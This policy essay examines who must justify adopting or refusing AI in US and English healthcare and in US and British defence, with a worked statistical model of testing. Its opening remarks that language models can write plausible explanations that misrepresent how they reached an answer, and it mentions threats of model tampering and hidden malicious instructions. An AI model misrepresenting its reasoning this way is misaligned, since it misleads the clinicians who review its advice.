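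The exemption moves the burden from the maker to the clinician, who is supposed to catch mistakes by reviewing the basis for the software's advice. But the fourth condition requires only that the software make this review possible, and a doctor with twenty patients waiting may not do it. Language models make this review harder because they can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how they arrived at the answer.

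### The model card

Many predictive tools reach clinicians through the electronic health record, the software they use to read notes and order drugs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs, and nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified products.

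ONC (2024) used that leverage in a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists what these covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed in validation. The set became known as a "model card" and was often compared to a nutrition label. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools.

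HTI-1 set no minimum performance standard, so a developer could disclose mediocre results and keep its certificate. The rule required developers to inform hospitals, but not to show that their tools worked. Disclosure can still expose a bad design. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a program that hospitals and insurers across the country used to choose patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs to estimate medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Someone reading a card that named cost as the predicted outcome would at least have had a reason to ask whether cost was a fair measure of illness.

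### The repeal of the model card

In December 2025 ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would drop the model cards. According to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that contained the model card.

California's letter of objection sets out and answers ONC's four reasons for removing the requirement. First, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. Second, it said the savings and benefits it had expected from the cards had not appeared. Third, it said developers of certified records software had to supply cards while other technology companies selling similar AI did not. Fourth, it argued that removing the requirement would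 reduce costs and so promote innovation.

The proposal came less than a year after the cards became compulsory, which left little time to study whether they helped. ONC counted the lack of research as a reason for repeal, and so placed the burden of justification on those who wanted to keep the rule. Whately had described the same argument against restrictions.

California's main evidence came from an inquiry that its attorney general began in August 2022 into how hospitals handle racial bias in commercial software. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how the vendor had built its models. Some had removed race from their data but reported no internal check on whether this reduced bias. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about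 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

This evidence shows that hospitals lacked information, but not that the cards supplied it in a form they could use. The inquiry began before HTI-1 existed, and members of a group that promotes its own model cards are likely to favour transparency. California concedes that some providers may struggle with the cards and argues that the cards should be improved. Its stronger argument is that ONC considered the developers' costs and neglected the hospitals'. A federal nondiscrimination rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. A hospital without a card still has this duty but must find the information elsewhere.

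ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. A hospital that bought a predictive tool from a company outside the certification program might get no card, although the risk to patients was the same. Extending the duty to every vendor would also have fixed the inequality, but ONC's program covers only vendors that seek certification.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC abandoned most of the removals it had proposed, but it still removed the model cards and the risk-management duty. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments had opposed removing the cards, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were meant more for a hospital's purchasing and safety teams than for a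 clinician in the middle of a shift. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of records software, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments in general terms while it studied the rule.

In the final rule, ONC also reasoned that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. This leaves a gap, because the FDA does not review decision support that meets the four conditions in the Cures Act, and the nondiscrimination rule does not require alerts to be accurate. A sepsis alert could fail equally often for every group of patients and still comply with the rule.

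The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the US government's audit office. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital that depends on one vendor for its entire records system has less bargaining power and often fewer staff who could test the tool.

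### The federal push for adoption

While HHS was proposing to ask less of developers, it also published a request for information on 19 December 2025 on how to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. It named regulation, reimbursement, and research and development as the levers. In the announcement, HHS distinguished this effort from its AI strategy, which covers the department's own use of AI. The strategy sets a presumption in favour of adoption inside the department but contains no instructions for private hospitals.

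Officials reported on the responses at an online event on 25 June 2026. According to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, the health sector had asked for a coordinated strategy across agencies, support with implementation and governance, and help in evaluating tools. The request for help with evaluation is in tension with HTI-5, which was then still a proposal to remove one of the few standard sources of evaluation results.

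HHS's transcript *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026) shows how strongly the department now favours adoption. Arman Sharma, a senior HHS official, said of new AI tools that "they actually have to be adopted". A colleague cited a study in which an AI-led coaching program for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human-led one.

The most ambitious project came from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds high-risk health research. Its ADVOCATE program supports teams building an AI agent for people with heart failure that could diagnose problems and prescribe or change medication without first sending the patient to a clinician. Haider Warraich, who runs the program, explained that almost half of US counties have no cardiologist. ADVOCATE also funds a separate system to help people supervise such agents after deployment, and it is recruiting health systems to test them in randomised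 clinical trials. The federal government is therefore both promoting AI and paying for thorough testing. A hospital that buys an ordinary decision-support tool gets no such evidence unless it or the vendor arranges a study.

The Administration for Community Living, which serves older and disabled people, described prizes for AI that helps caregivers at home. Its judges score entries partly on safety, reliability and human accountability. The FDA's Rick Abramson promised clearer rules and oversight in proportion to risk, before and after sale, but gave no details because the agency was still developing its policy. He said clinical AI often behaves very differently once it is on the market, which is a reason to monitor it more after sale. HTI-5 has since weakened the federal requirement for such monitoring of records software.

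### Whether anyone must justify refusing AI

So far, the federal turn towards adoption has consisted of encouragement and lower barriers. None of these measures obliges a clinician or hospital to justify refusing AI. The HHS strategy applies to the department itself, the request for information consisted of questions, and the June event offered research money, prizes and promises of guidance. FDA clearance allows a company to sell a device but doesn't require anyone to buy it. HTI-5 lightens the burden on developers without placing one on people who decline their products.

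Medicare could change this by paying more for care delivered with AI, much as the government used payments to spread electronic health records. The June speakers discussed regulation and research but not reimbursement, which has the most direct effect on hospitals.

Malpractice law could also produce such a burden without any new rule. Doctors usually avoid liability by following the ordinary practice of their profession, which for now rarely requires AI. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held ophthalmologists liable for not testing a woman in her thirties for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and could have saved her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, but a patient could make the same argument about an inexpensive AI check that would have caught a tumour. The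 doctor would then have to explain why nobody had run it.

A hospital can also impose the burden on its own staff. Many records systems already prompt prescribers to enter a reason before overriding a drug interaction warning. A hospital could apply the same design to AI recommendations by changing the system's settings, without any change in the law.

### State limits on therapy and insurance denials

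Several states have meanwhile restricted AI in the two areas where legislators most feared its use without a clinician.

| State law | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy (2025) | AI conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own | Administrative and supporting work under a licensed professional |
| Nevada, mental health (2025) | Offering AI as a provider of mental health care | Administrative support that a professional reviews |
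| California, insurance (in force 2025) | AI denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | AI assistance, if a qualified clinician makes the decision |
| Texas, insurance (2025) | An automated system making an adverse decision, even in part | Administrative support and fraud detection |
| Arizona, insurance (in force July 2026) | Denial on medical grounds without a medical director's individual review | Approval without that review |

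The therapy laws do more than place the burden of proof on the adopter. Under the Illinois law, a company could not offer an AI therapist, however good its trial results, unless the legislature changed the law. This protects people in distress from untested chatbots, but it may also leave some people without help where human therapists are scarce. The Illinois supreme court, by contrast, authorises AI in court filings by default, so rules can differ widely even within one state.

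The insurance laws put the burden on denials. An insurer's software may help approve a treatment quickly, but a person with medical training must take responsibility for refusing it. This makes sense if a wrongful denial harms a patient more than a wrongful approval harms the insurer. California's attorney general has also warned that existing state law may prohibit an insurer from using AI to override a doctor's view of necessary treatment where this could harm the patient. The review is the weak point. Arizona requires the medical director to exercise independent judgment, but a director with hundreds of files to clear could sign most of them after a glance.

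Records from WISeR, a six-state Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments, suggest that real human review can lead to many more approvals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Many patients would have lost coverage if the software's initial result had been final, although not every such result was necessarily an error, since the software might be designed to pass every doubtful case to a person. The vendors receive part of their pay from the savings on denied care, which gives them little reason to correct an overly strict program. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent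 compliance demands, without announcing it, to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

State insurance laws do not apply to a federal program such as WISeR, and federal law also exempts from them the many employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. At the June event, Sharma also described a push by the administration, begun in December 2025, to eliminate what he called a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

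### Burdens on the hospital in England

England differs from the United States most in what it requires of hospitals before they use a health IT system. Two national clinical safety standards require both the system's maker (DCB0129) and the NHS organisation that deploys it (DCB0160) to assess its risks. Before the system goes live, the organisation must have a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and a written safety case that identifies hazards and explains how staff will control them. A US hospital may choose to do the same, but no general federal rule requires it to.

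The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), places a lighter burden on some makers. Great Britain's 2002 device regulations let the makers of many software products place them in the lowest risk class and declare their own compliance. The EU's newer device regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, where an outside body must assess it. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

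NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, shows how the English requirements combine. The guidance treats a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation as a likely medical device and expects it to have at least the lowest class of registration. An organisation using one must also complete a safety case and a data protection assessment, and it may be liable if the product does not comply. A doctor who types notes by hand needs none of this paperwork. In June 2025 NHS England warned organisations about the spread of scribes that did not meet the standards, so the requirements had evidently not stopped some organisations from using them.

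The government now wants to make adoption easier. Its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025 promised an "innovator passport", under which a product that one NHS organisation has assessed thoroughly would not have to repeat that assessment at the next. This would greatly reduce repeated work, but it would also make the first assessment matter far more, because a program that works well in a London teaching hospital may do worse in a small coastal one with older scanners and different patients.

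The plan also comes close to placing the burden on those who refuse a tool. When NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, recommends a medicine through technology appraisal, local NHS bodies must normally fund it within about three months. The plan promised to extend that process to some devices, diagnostics and digital products. If NICE recommended an AI tool through this process, a local body could no longer decline to pay for it simply because it doubted the evidence. Clinicians would still decide whether the tool suited a particular patient.

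## How military rules assign the burden

An American hospital that buys a scan-reading program can rely on the FDA, but no outside regulator approves the software an army uses. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys its own weapons, tests them and decides when to use them. Congress is the main outside check, so it matters whether a safeguard is in a statute, which the defense secretary must obey, or in a department directive, which the secretary can rewrite. The older rules in both mostly place the burden on the adopter. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, began reversing that burden in the department's own rules.

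### Testing before full production

Under section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that supply weapons for trials, until it has completed initial operational testing. In this testing, troops use the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions, and computer modelling alone does not count. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programs it examines, must approve the test plan in advance. After the testing, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

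The operational testing requirement is a heavier burden than any court places on its AI tools. Weapons are tested under realistic conditions, and the law largely keeps the contractor's staff out of the test. The requirement's weakness is that a bad result does not by itself stop production. The defense secretary must wait for the report but may buy the weapon anyway, knowing that Congress has read the criticism. Bad results do sometimes end a program, as in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after operational tests convinced him that it improved too little on existing weapons to justify its cost.

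AI fits this statute poorly. Software has no low-rate production, because a second copy costs almost nothing. Programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, which Hegseth made the preferred route for software in March 2025, do not normally count as major programs. The test director can still place such a program under oversight, but a language model rented from a vendor could reach millions of staff without meeting the condition in section 4171.

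### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director's office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that no statute required, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office's duties under section 4171 stayed the same.

The public evidence shows how much capacity the office lost, but not which faults it has missed because of the cuts. Faults that testers miss stay hidden until the weapon is in use, so the harm from the cuts may take years to appear. Hegseth may also be right that some of the office's work duplicated testing by the army, navy and air force.

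The timing was awkward for AI. The office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in 2024. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes the manual's requirement that the government's test data be independent of the contractor's training data. Without that separation, a model can score well because it was trained on the test examples. But collecting and labelling independent data takes staff.

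### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's main rule on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

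It requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. At the second, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum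 error rate, so the three officials decide what is acceptable.

The directive deals with updates better than most of the court policies. A new version with a substantially different algorithm, target set or operating environment needs both approvals again. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before.

The directive's exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operator picks the target, are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Both must still be tested. The directive does not cover software that is not itself part of a weapon. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve might therefore never reach the three officials, even if the officer has only seconds to consider each target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the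 software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It is hard to establish how often weapons have gone through the review or received a waiver. Breaking Defense cited a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed the review, and inferred that either no program had met the criteria or some had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the process. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or they may have had none to propose.

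In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress has since required the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The deputy secretary can still grant a waiver before Congress is notified, but the department then has to justify the decision.

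The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". Congress had stated a preference for unmanned systems as early as 2006, but the memorandum extends much further, to office software, intelligence and planning. Although it never uses the word "presumption", several of its clauses make refusing or delaying AI the choice that needs justifying.

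The plainest example is the rule on sharing data. The Chief Digital and AI Office may direct any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies the office's request must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who will either resolve the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. The clause is meant to make officials give way if they are only protecting their own control over the data, and they probably will. Officials with a good reason to refuse, such as protecting an informant, can probably state it within a week.

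Commanders may also have to justify leaving AI out of exercises to protect their funding. The department's director of cost assessment will review exercises and experiments that "do not meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy for "resourcing adjustment". Cuts are not automatic, and a commander could explain, for instance, that troops need to practise fighting with their networks jammed. But adding a token AI tool to the exercise would be easier, and the memorandum does not define "meaningfully".

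Future funding for the AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Mission impact is a sensible test if somebody measures it well, but usage is a poor one because staff ordered to adopt a tool will use it whether or not it helps them.

The memorandum also calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant an authorization to operate, which is mainly a judgment about security. Courtney, a navy engineering officer, reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Vendors now replace their models so often that a model might be out of date by the end of a six-month review. But each replacement may behave differently from the last, and the 30-day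 deadline also leaves less time to find out what has changed.

Hegseth justifies this pace with one comparison, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. The memorandum neither defines the term nor offers evidence for the comparison. The comparison may well hold for a program that drafts travel forms, but imperfect alignment in a weapon could mean firing at the wrong people. Under this comparison, an official with incomplete evidence about either kind of system should favor moving quickly, so it has the same effect as a presumption for adoption.

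The next clause has drawn the most criticism. Under it, the department "must eliminate blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it orders the removal of obstacles to testing, which could mean more test ranges and quicker access to them. But the word "other" implies that testing is one of the policies that slow things down, and most critics have read it that way. Hegseth's speech three days later doesn't settle the question. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to the same activities, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks".

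The memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board under the research under secretary. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum does not specify what an applicant must prove, whether the board must record its reasons or how long a waiver lasts.

The memorandum still provides for testing. One of its seven flagship projects builds combat simulations, and another pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. But it moves much of the learning to the period after operators have the system, through "continuous field experimentation" with feedback in days. This applies Thierer's argument for permissionless trial and error to an army, although he exempts autonomous weapons from it.

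### What the board cannot waive

The board's reach depends on where each safeguard comes from.

| Safeguard | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Statute | No |
| Department-wide policy on AI security and governance | Fiscal 2026 act, section 1512 | No |
| Framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures | Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | No |
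| Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | No |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | Unclear; the directive gives this power to the deputy secretary |
| Test data independent of the contractor's | Department manual | Apparently yes |

The fiscal 2026 act became law three weeks before the memorandum. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a policy covering threats such as tampering with a model or hiding malicious instructions in its input. Section 1533 required the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to develop performance standards for AI models and procedures for testing them. Congress required standards but left the department to decide how demanding to make them, so a lenient framework could satisfy section 1533 without stopping any model.

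The other weakness is the word "non-statutory". Most of what makes military testing thorough, including the independent test data and the checks on whether a weapon can resist deception, comes from directives and manuals rather than statutes. If the board excused a weapon from the senior review, lawyers might also dispute whether Congress had to be notified, because the notice requirement covers waivers issued under Directive 3000.09 and the board's authority comes from a different document.

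NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, restores some of the balance. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also orders "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems, with standard methods due within 120 days. It calls for an AI test range if money is available. A board that reports to the defense secretary has no evident power to set these orders aside. But nobody outside the government can enforce them, because the memorandum expressly creates no rights that a court could uphold.

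### The argument from competition

The case for putting the burden on those who refuse AI rests on competition with rivals. Hegseth calls military AI a race, and the White House contends that competitors are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy's software finds targets faster, soldiers die while their own side is still testing. As with the drug lag, those deaths would not appear in the department's test results. Faster adoption might also protect civilians. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to bystanders.

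However, an untested weapon may fail no matter how fast a rival is moving. An enemy also has reason to look for inputs that fool the weapon, which is why Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adversaries who adapt. Gallego (2026), a senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, raised this concern in a letter to Hegseth about the 90-day rewrite of the directive. DefenseScoop reports that he warned that hasty revision risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might close their bases and airspace to US forces. An adversary could provoke such an incident by manipulating a system that had been fielded too soon.

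The race is also a stronger reason for speed in some tasks than in others. The memorandum applies the same measures of speed to missile defense, where failing to adopt a better system could be fatal, as to document search, where a six-month delay is a nuisance. The older rule already allowed for emergencies, because the deputy secretary could waive the senior review. A supporter of the board would answer that waivers at that level are too slow and rare for thousands of software decisions. That is probably true of office tools, but it is less persuasive for weapons.

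Some delays also do nothing to improve safety. According to Courtney, each service sets its own threshold for adequate test evidence, and one service's certification of a model carries no presumptive weight with another. The navy, for example, would have to start testing from scratch on a maintenance program that the air force had already tested on aircraft engines. A shared standard would save months without dropping a test, provided the navy still checked what was different about its ships. Courtney faults the board for dealing with such obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and proposes a standing certification pathway with several levels of assurance.

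### Whether governance has become an exception

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary on procurement law, makes the main legal case against the memorandum. It argues that Hegseth treats oversight and speed as a direct trade-off. A safeguard that used to apply to everyone becomes a "negotiable exception", because a program manager who dislikes it can ask the board to remove it. The official defending the safeguard then carries the burden of justifying it to the board each month.

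In the board's defense, it has no power over statutes, and the department has always been free to change its own rules. Some of those rules are surely outdated, and a single board working to a schedule might be more orderly than the informal exemptions that busy officials already grant. This defense would be stronger if the memorandum required the board to record its reasons. The deputy secretary's waivers now go to Congress with a rationale and an end date, but the memorandum does not require the same of the board.

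The commentary's best argument is that discretion to waive requirements only works well with staff who can tell which ones are vital, and the department has been losing procurement officials to retirement, buyouts and layoffs. The cuts at the test office make this problem worse. A board that hears from an eager program manager but no experienced tester is likely to approve too much, whatever its legal limits.

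### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also refuse uses that the law allows, because AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models. The January memorandum directs the department to use models free of such limits and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language covers autonomous weapons, which US policy permits after senior review.

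Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government authorized for classified networks. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the administration responded in February and March 2026 by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and cancelling its federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two parallel lawsuits.

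The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that troops cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw. If the few companies with the best models all imposed the same limits, private firms would in effect be writing military policy. On the other side, the department can plan around a limit agreed before purchase, but not around a vendor disabling the tool in mid-battle. A "lawful" standard also does not ensure performance, since a legal weapon may still hit the wrong target too often. The developer may know more than its customer about how the model fails.

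The clause requires a supplier to accept every lawful use or lose the business. In the terms used for courts and hospitals, this goes beyond a rebuttable presumption, because it gives the supplier no procedure for keeping a restriction by showing that a particular use is unsafe. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, suggests that some of them may need one product for the military and another for other customers.

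NSPM-11 then extended the approach beyond the Pentagon. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy, which includes a ban on vendors being able to disable or degrade a system the military relies on. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. Freedberg describes the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, as a case for such an exception. An agency therefore has to give more reasons to keep the disfavoured supplier than to skip a test.

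Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

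Congress may settle part of the dispute. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the next defense authorization bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If it became law, it would narrow what "any lawful use" covers without relying on a vendor's policy or the Barrier Removal Board.

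### The British directive

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence puts the burden on the adopter for AI used anywhere in defence. Its directive on "dependable" AI, *JSP 936* (2024), covers logistics and intelligence tools as well as weapons. Teams must assess a system's ethical and safety risks and manage them throughout its life, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater. Each major defence organisation must also name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

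The British directive is broad enough to cover a gap in the American Directive 3000.09, under which software that only advises on targets can avoid senior review. The American rule is more exact about weapons, specifying which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must verify. The British directive relies more on the organisation that wants the system to judge what is proportionate.

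*JSP 936* is also only a departmental policy, and Britain has no counterpart to section 4171, so a future defence secretary could relax the policy without asking Parliament. British ministers feel the same pressure to hurry. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web", linking sensors to weapons with the help of AI, by 2027. A project with a fixed deadline and a flexible standard of proof will tend to meet the deadline by accepting weaker proof.

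## What formal models predict about testing

The side that bears the burden of justification has a reason to pay for tests, while the other side can wait. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the choice to test or wait, usually for medicines, licences or new technologies. These models can show how much evidence each default would produce under stated assumptions, and which assumption someone must reject to reach a different answer. They cannot show how often a hospital's software is faulty.

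### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the available tools have a hidden flaw. A sound tool passes every trial, while a flawed one passes each trial with probability 0.7. If the trials are independent, a flawed tool passes two in a row with probability 0.49 and five in a row with probability 0.17. One failure proves the tool is flawed, and each pass makes a flaw less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a tool is flawed after n passes and no failures is 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8).

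| Clean trials | Chance that the tool is flawed | Share of flawed tools caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 66% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 83% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tools are flawed. If the adopter must show that the chance of a flaw is below 5%, each tool needs five clean trials. The trials stop about 166 of the flawed tools, and the other 34 are adopted along with the 800 sound ones.

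A rule could instead admit a tool unless an objector raises the chance of a flaw above 50%. The chance starts at 20%, so without any trials every tool is admitted, including the 200 flawed ones. One failed trial would keep a tool out, but somebody has to run it. A single trial of an untested tool has only a 6% chance of exposing a flaw (20% times 30%), so an objector who pays for it needs to value blocking a flawed tool at about 17 times the trial's cost. Under the 5% rule, a proponent's tool has an 83% chance of passing all five trials, and the proponent will pay for them if approval is worth about five and a half times the cost of one.

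The assumed share of flawed tools matters as much as the threshold. Even the 5% rule would require no trials if 2% of tools were flawed, but it would require eight if 40% were. A rule that lets the vendor supply this figure therefore makes the burden much lighter.

### Faults that a pilot is too small to find

A careful trial can miss a rare fault. If a tool fails in 1 case per 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 26% for a 300-case pilot and 95% for a 3,000-case test. A million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. An institution can therefore meet an adopter's burden in good faith and still see failures once the tool is widely used.

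As a rule of thumb, the number of test cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault is three divided by the fault's rate, so a fault that occurs in 1 case per 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases. This assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, their chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault in 3,000 cases is 78% instead of 95%.

### How strong the evidence should be

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asks how strong evidence should have to be to maximise social welfare. His approach offers a way to choose between thresholds such as 5% and 50%. Most of the article concerns penalties for past acts, but one part covers permission for future ones, such as driving or running a nuclear plant, which is closer to AI adoption.

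In that setting, he considers what happens when a tribunal lowers the evidence it needs for a prohibition. The tribunal then blocks more harmful acts, and society gains the harm avoided minus any private benefit from those acts. It also blocks more harmless acts, and society loses their benefits. The best threshold is where the gain equals the loss, which need not be at 50%. For example, an examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive hazardous cargo than about an ordinary motorist.

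Each threshold in the worked example implies a ratio between the net harm a flawed tool does and the good a sound one does. Keeping a tool out until the chance of a flaw falls below 5% makes sense if the harm is 19 times the good, because 5% times 19 equals 95% times 1. Letting it in until the chance exceeds 50% makes sense if the harm and the good are equal. That may be true of software that books meeting rooms, but it is hard to believe of software that ranks military targets.

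Kaplow calls the default "immaterial" to his analysis because, once a tribunal has chosen the threshold, the default only settles ties. But he takes the quality of the evidence as given, while acknowledging that proof burdens also affect how much evidence the parties produce. If putting the burden on adopters produces five trials and putting it on refusers produces none, the tribunal sees different evidence in each case, and the default matters a great deal.

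### When a stricter standard produces less testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad. An evaluator, such as a drug regulator, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Results arrive gradually and are noisy, but both sides see them and nobody can falsify them. Approval is final, and both sides lose something from delay. The firm continues its research until the results are good enough to win approval or so poor that more research isn't worth the money.

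Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they loosely match to successive periods of US drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a firm in effect made a single request, and doctors accepted or rejected the drug based on the evidence offered. After 1938, the regulator could keep asking for more evidence. After 1962, it could commit in advance to a fixed standard.

A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence demands the most, since the firm pays for it. Firms foresee this and give up sooner when early results disappoint, abandoning some products that would have proved good. The regulator does better by committing to a lower standard, because firms then persist longer, and firms prefer this too. If research cost nothing and delay did no harm, this fixed standard would also be better than allowing only a single request, which lets in too many bad products. But once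 research is expensive enough, allowing only a single request produces higher total welfare than the fixed standard.

The same thing happens in the worked example if the rule lowers the acceptable chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%. The proponent then needs nine clean trials, and approval has to be worth nearly ten times the cost of one trial to justify starting. A vendor who values approval at seven times the cost of a trial would run up to five trials under the 5% rule, but would withdraw the tool without running any under the 1% rule.

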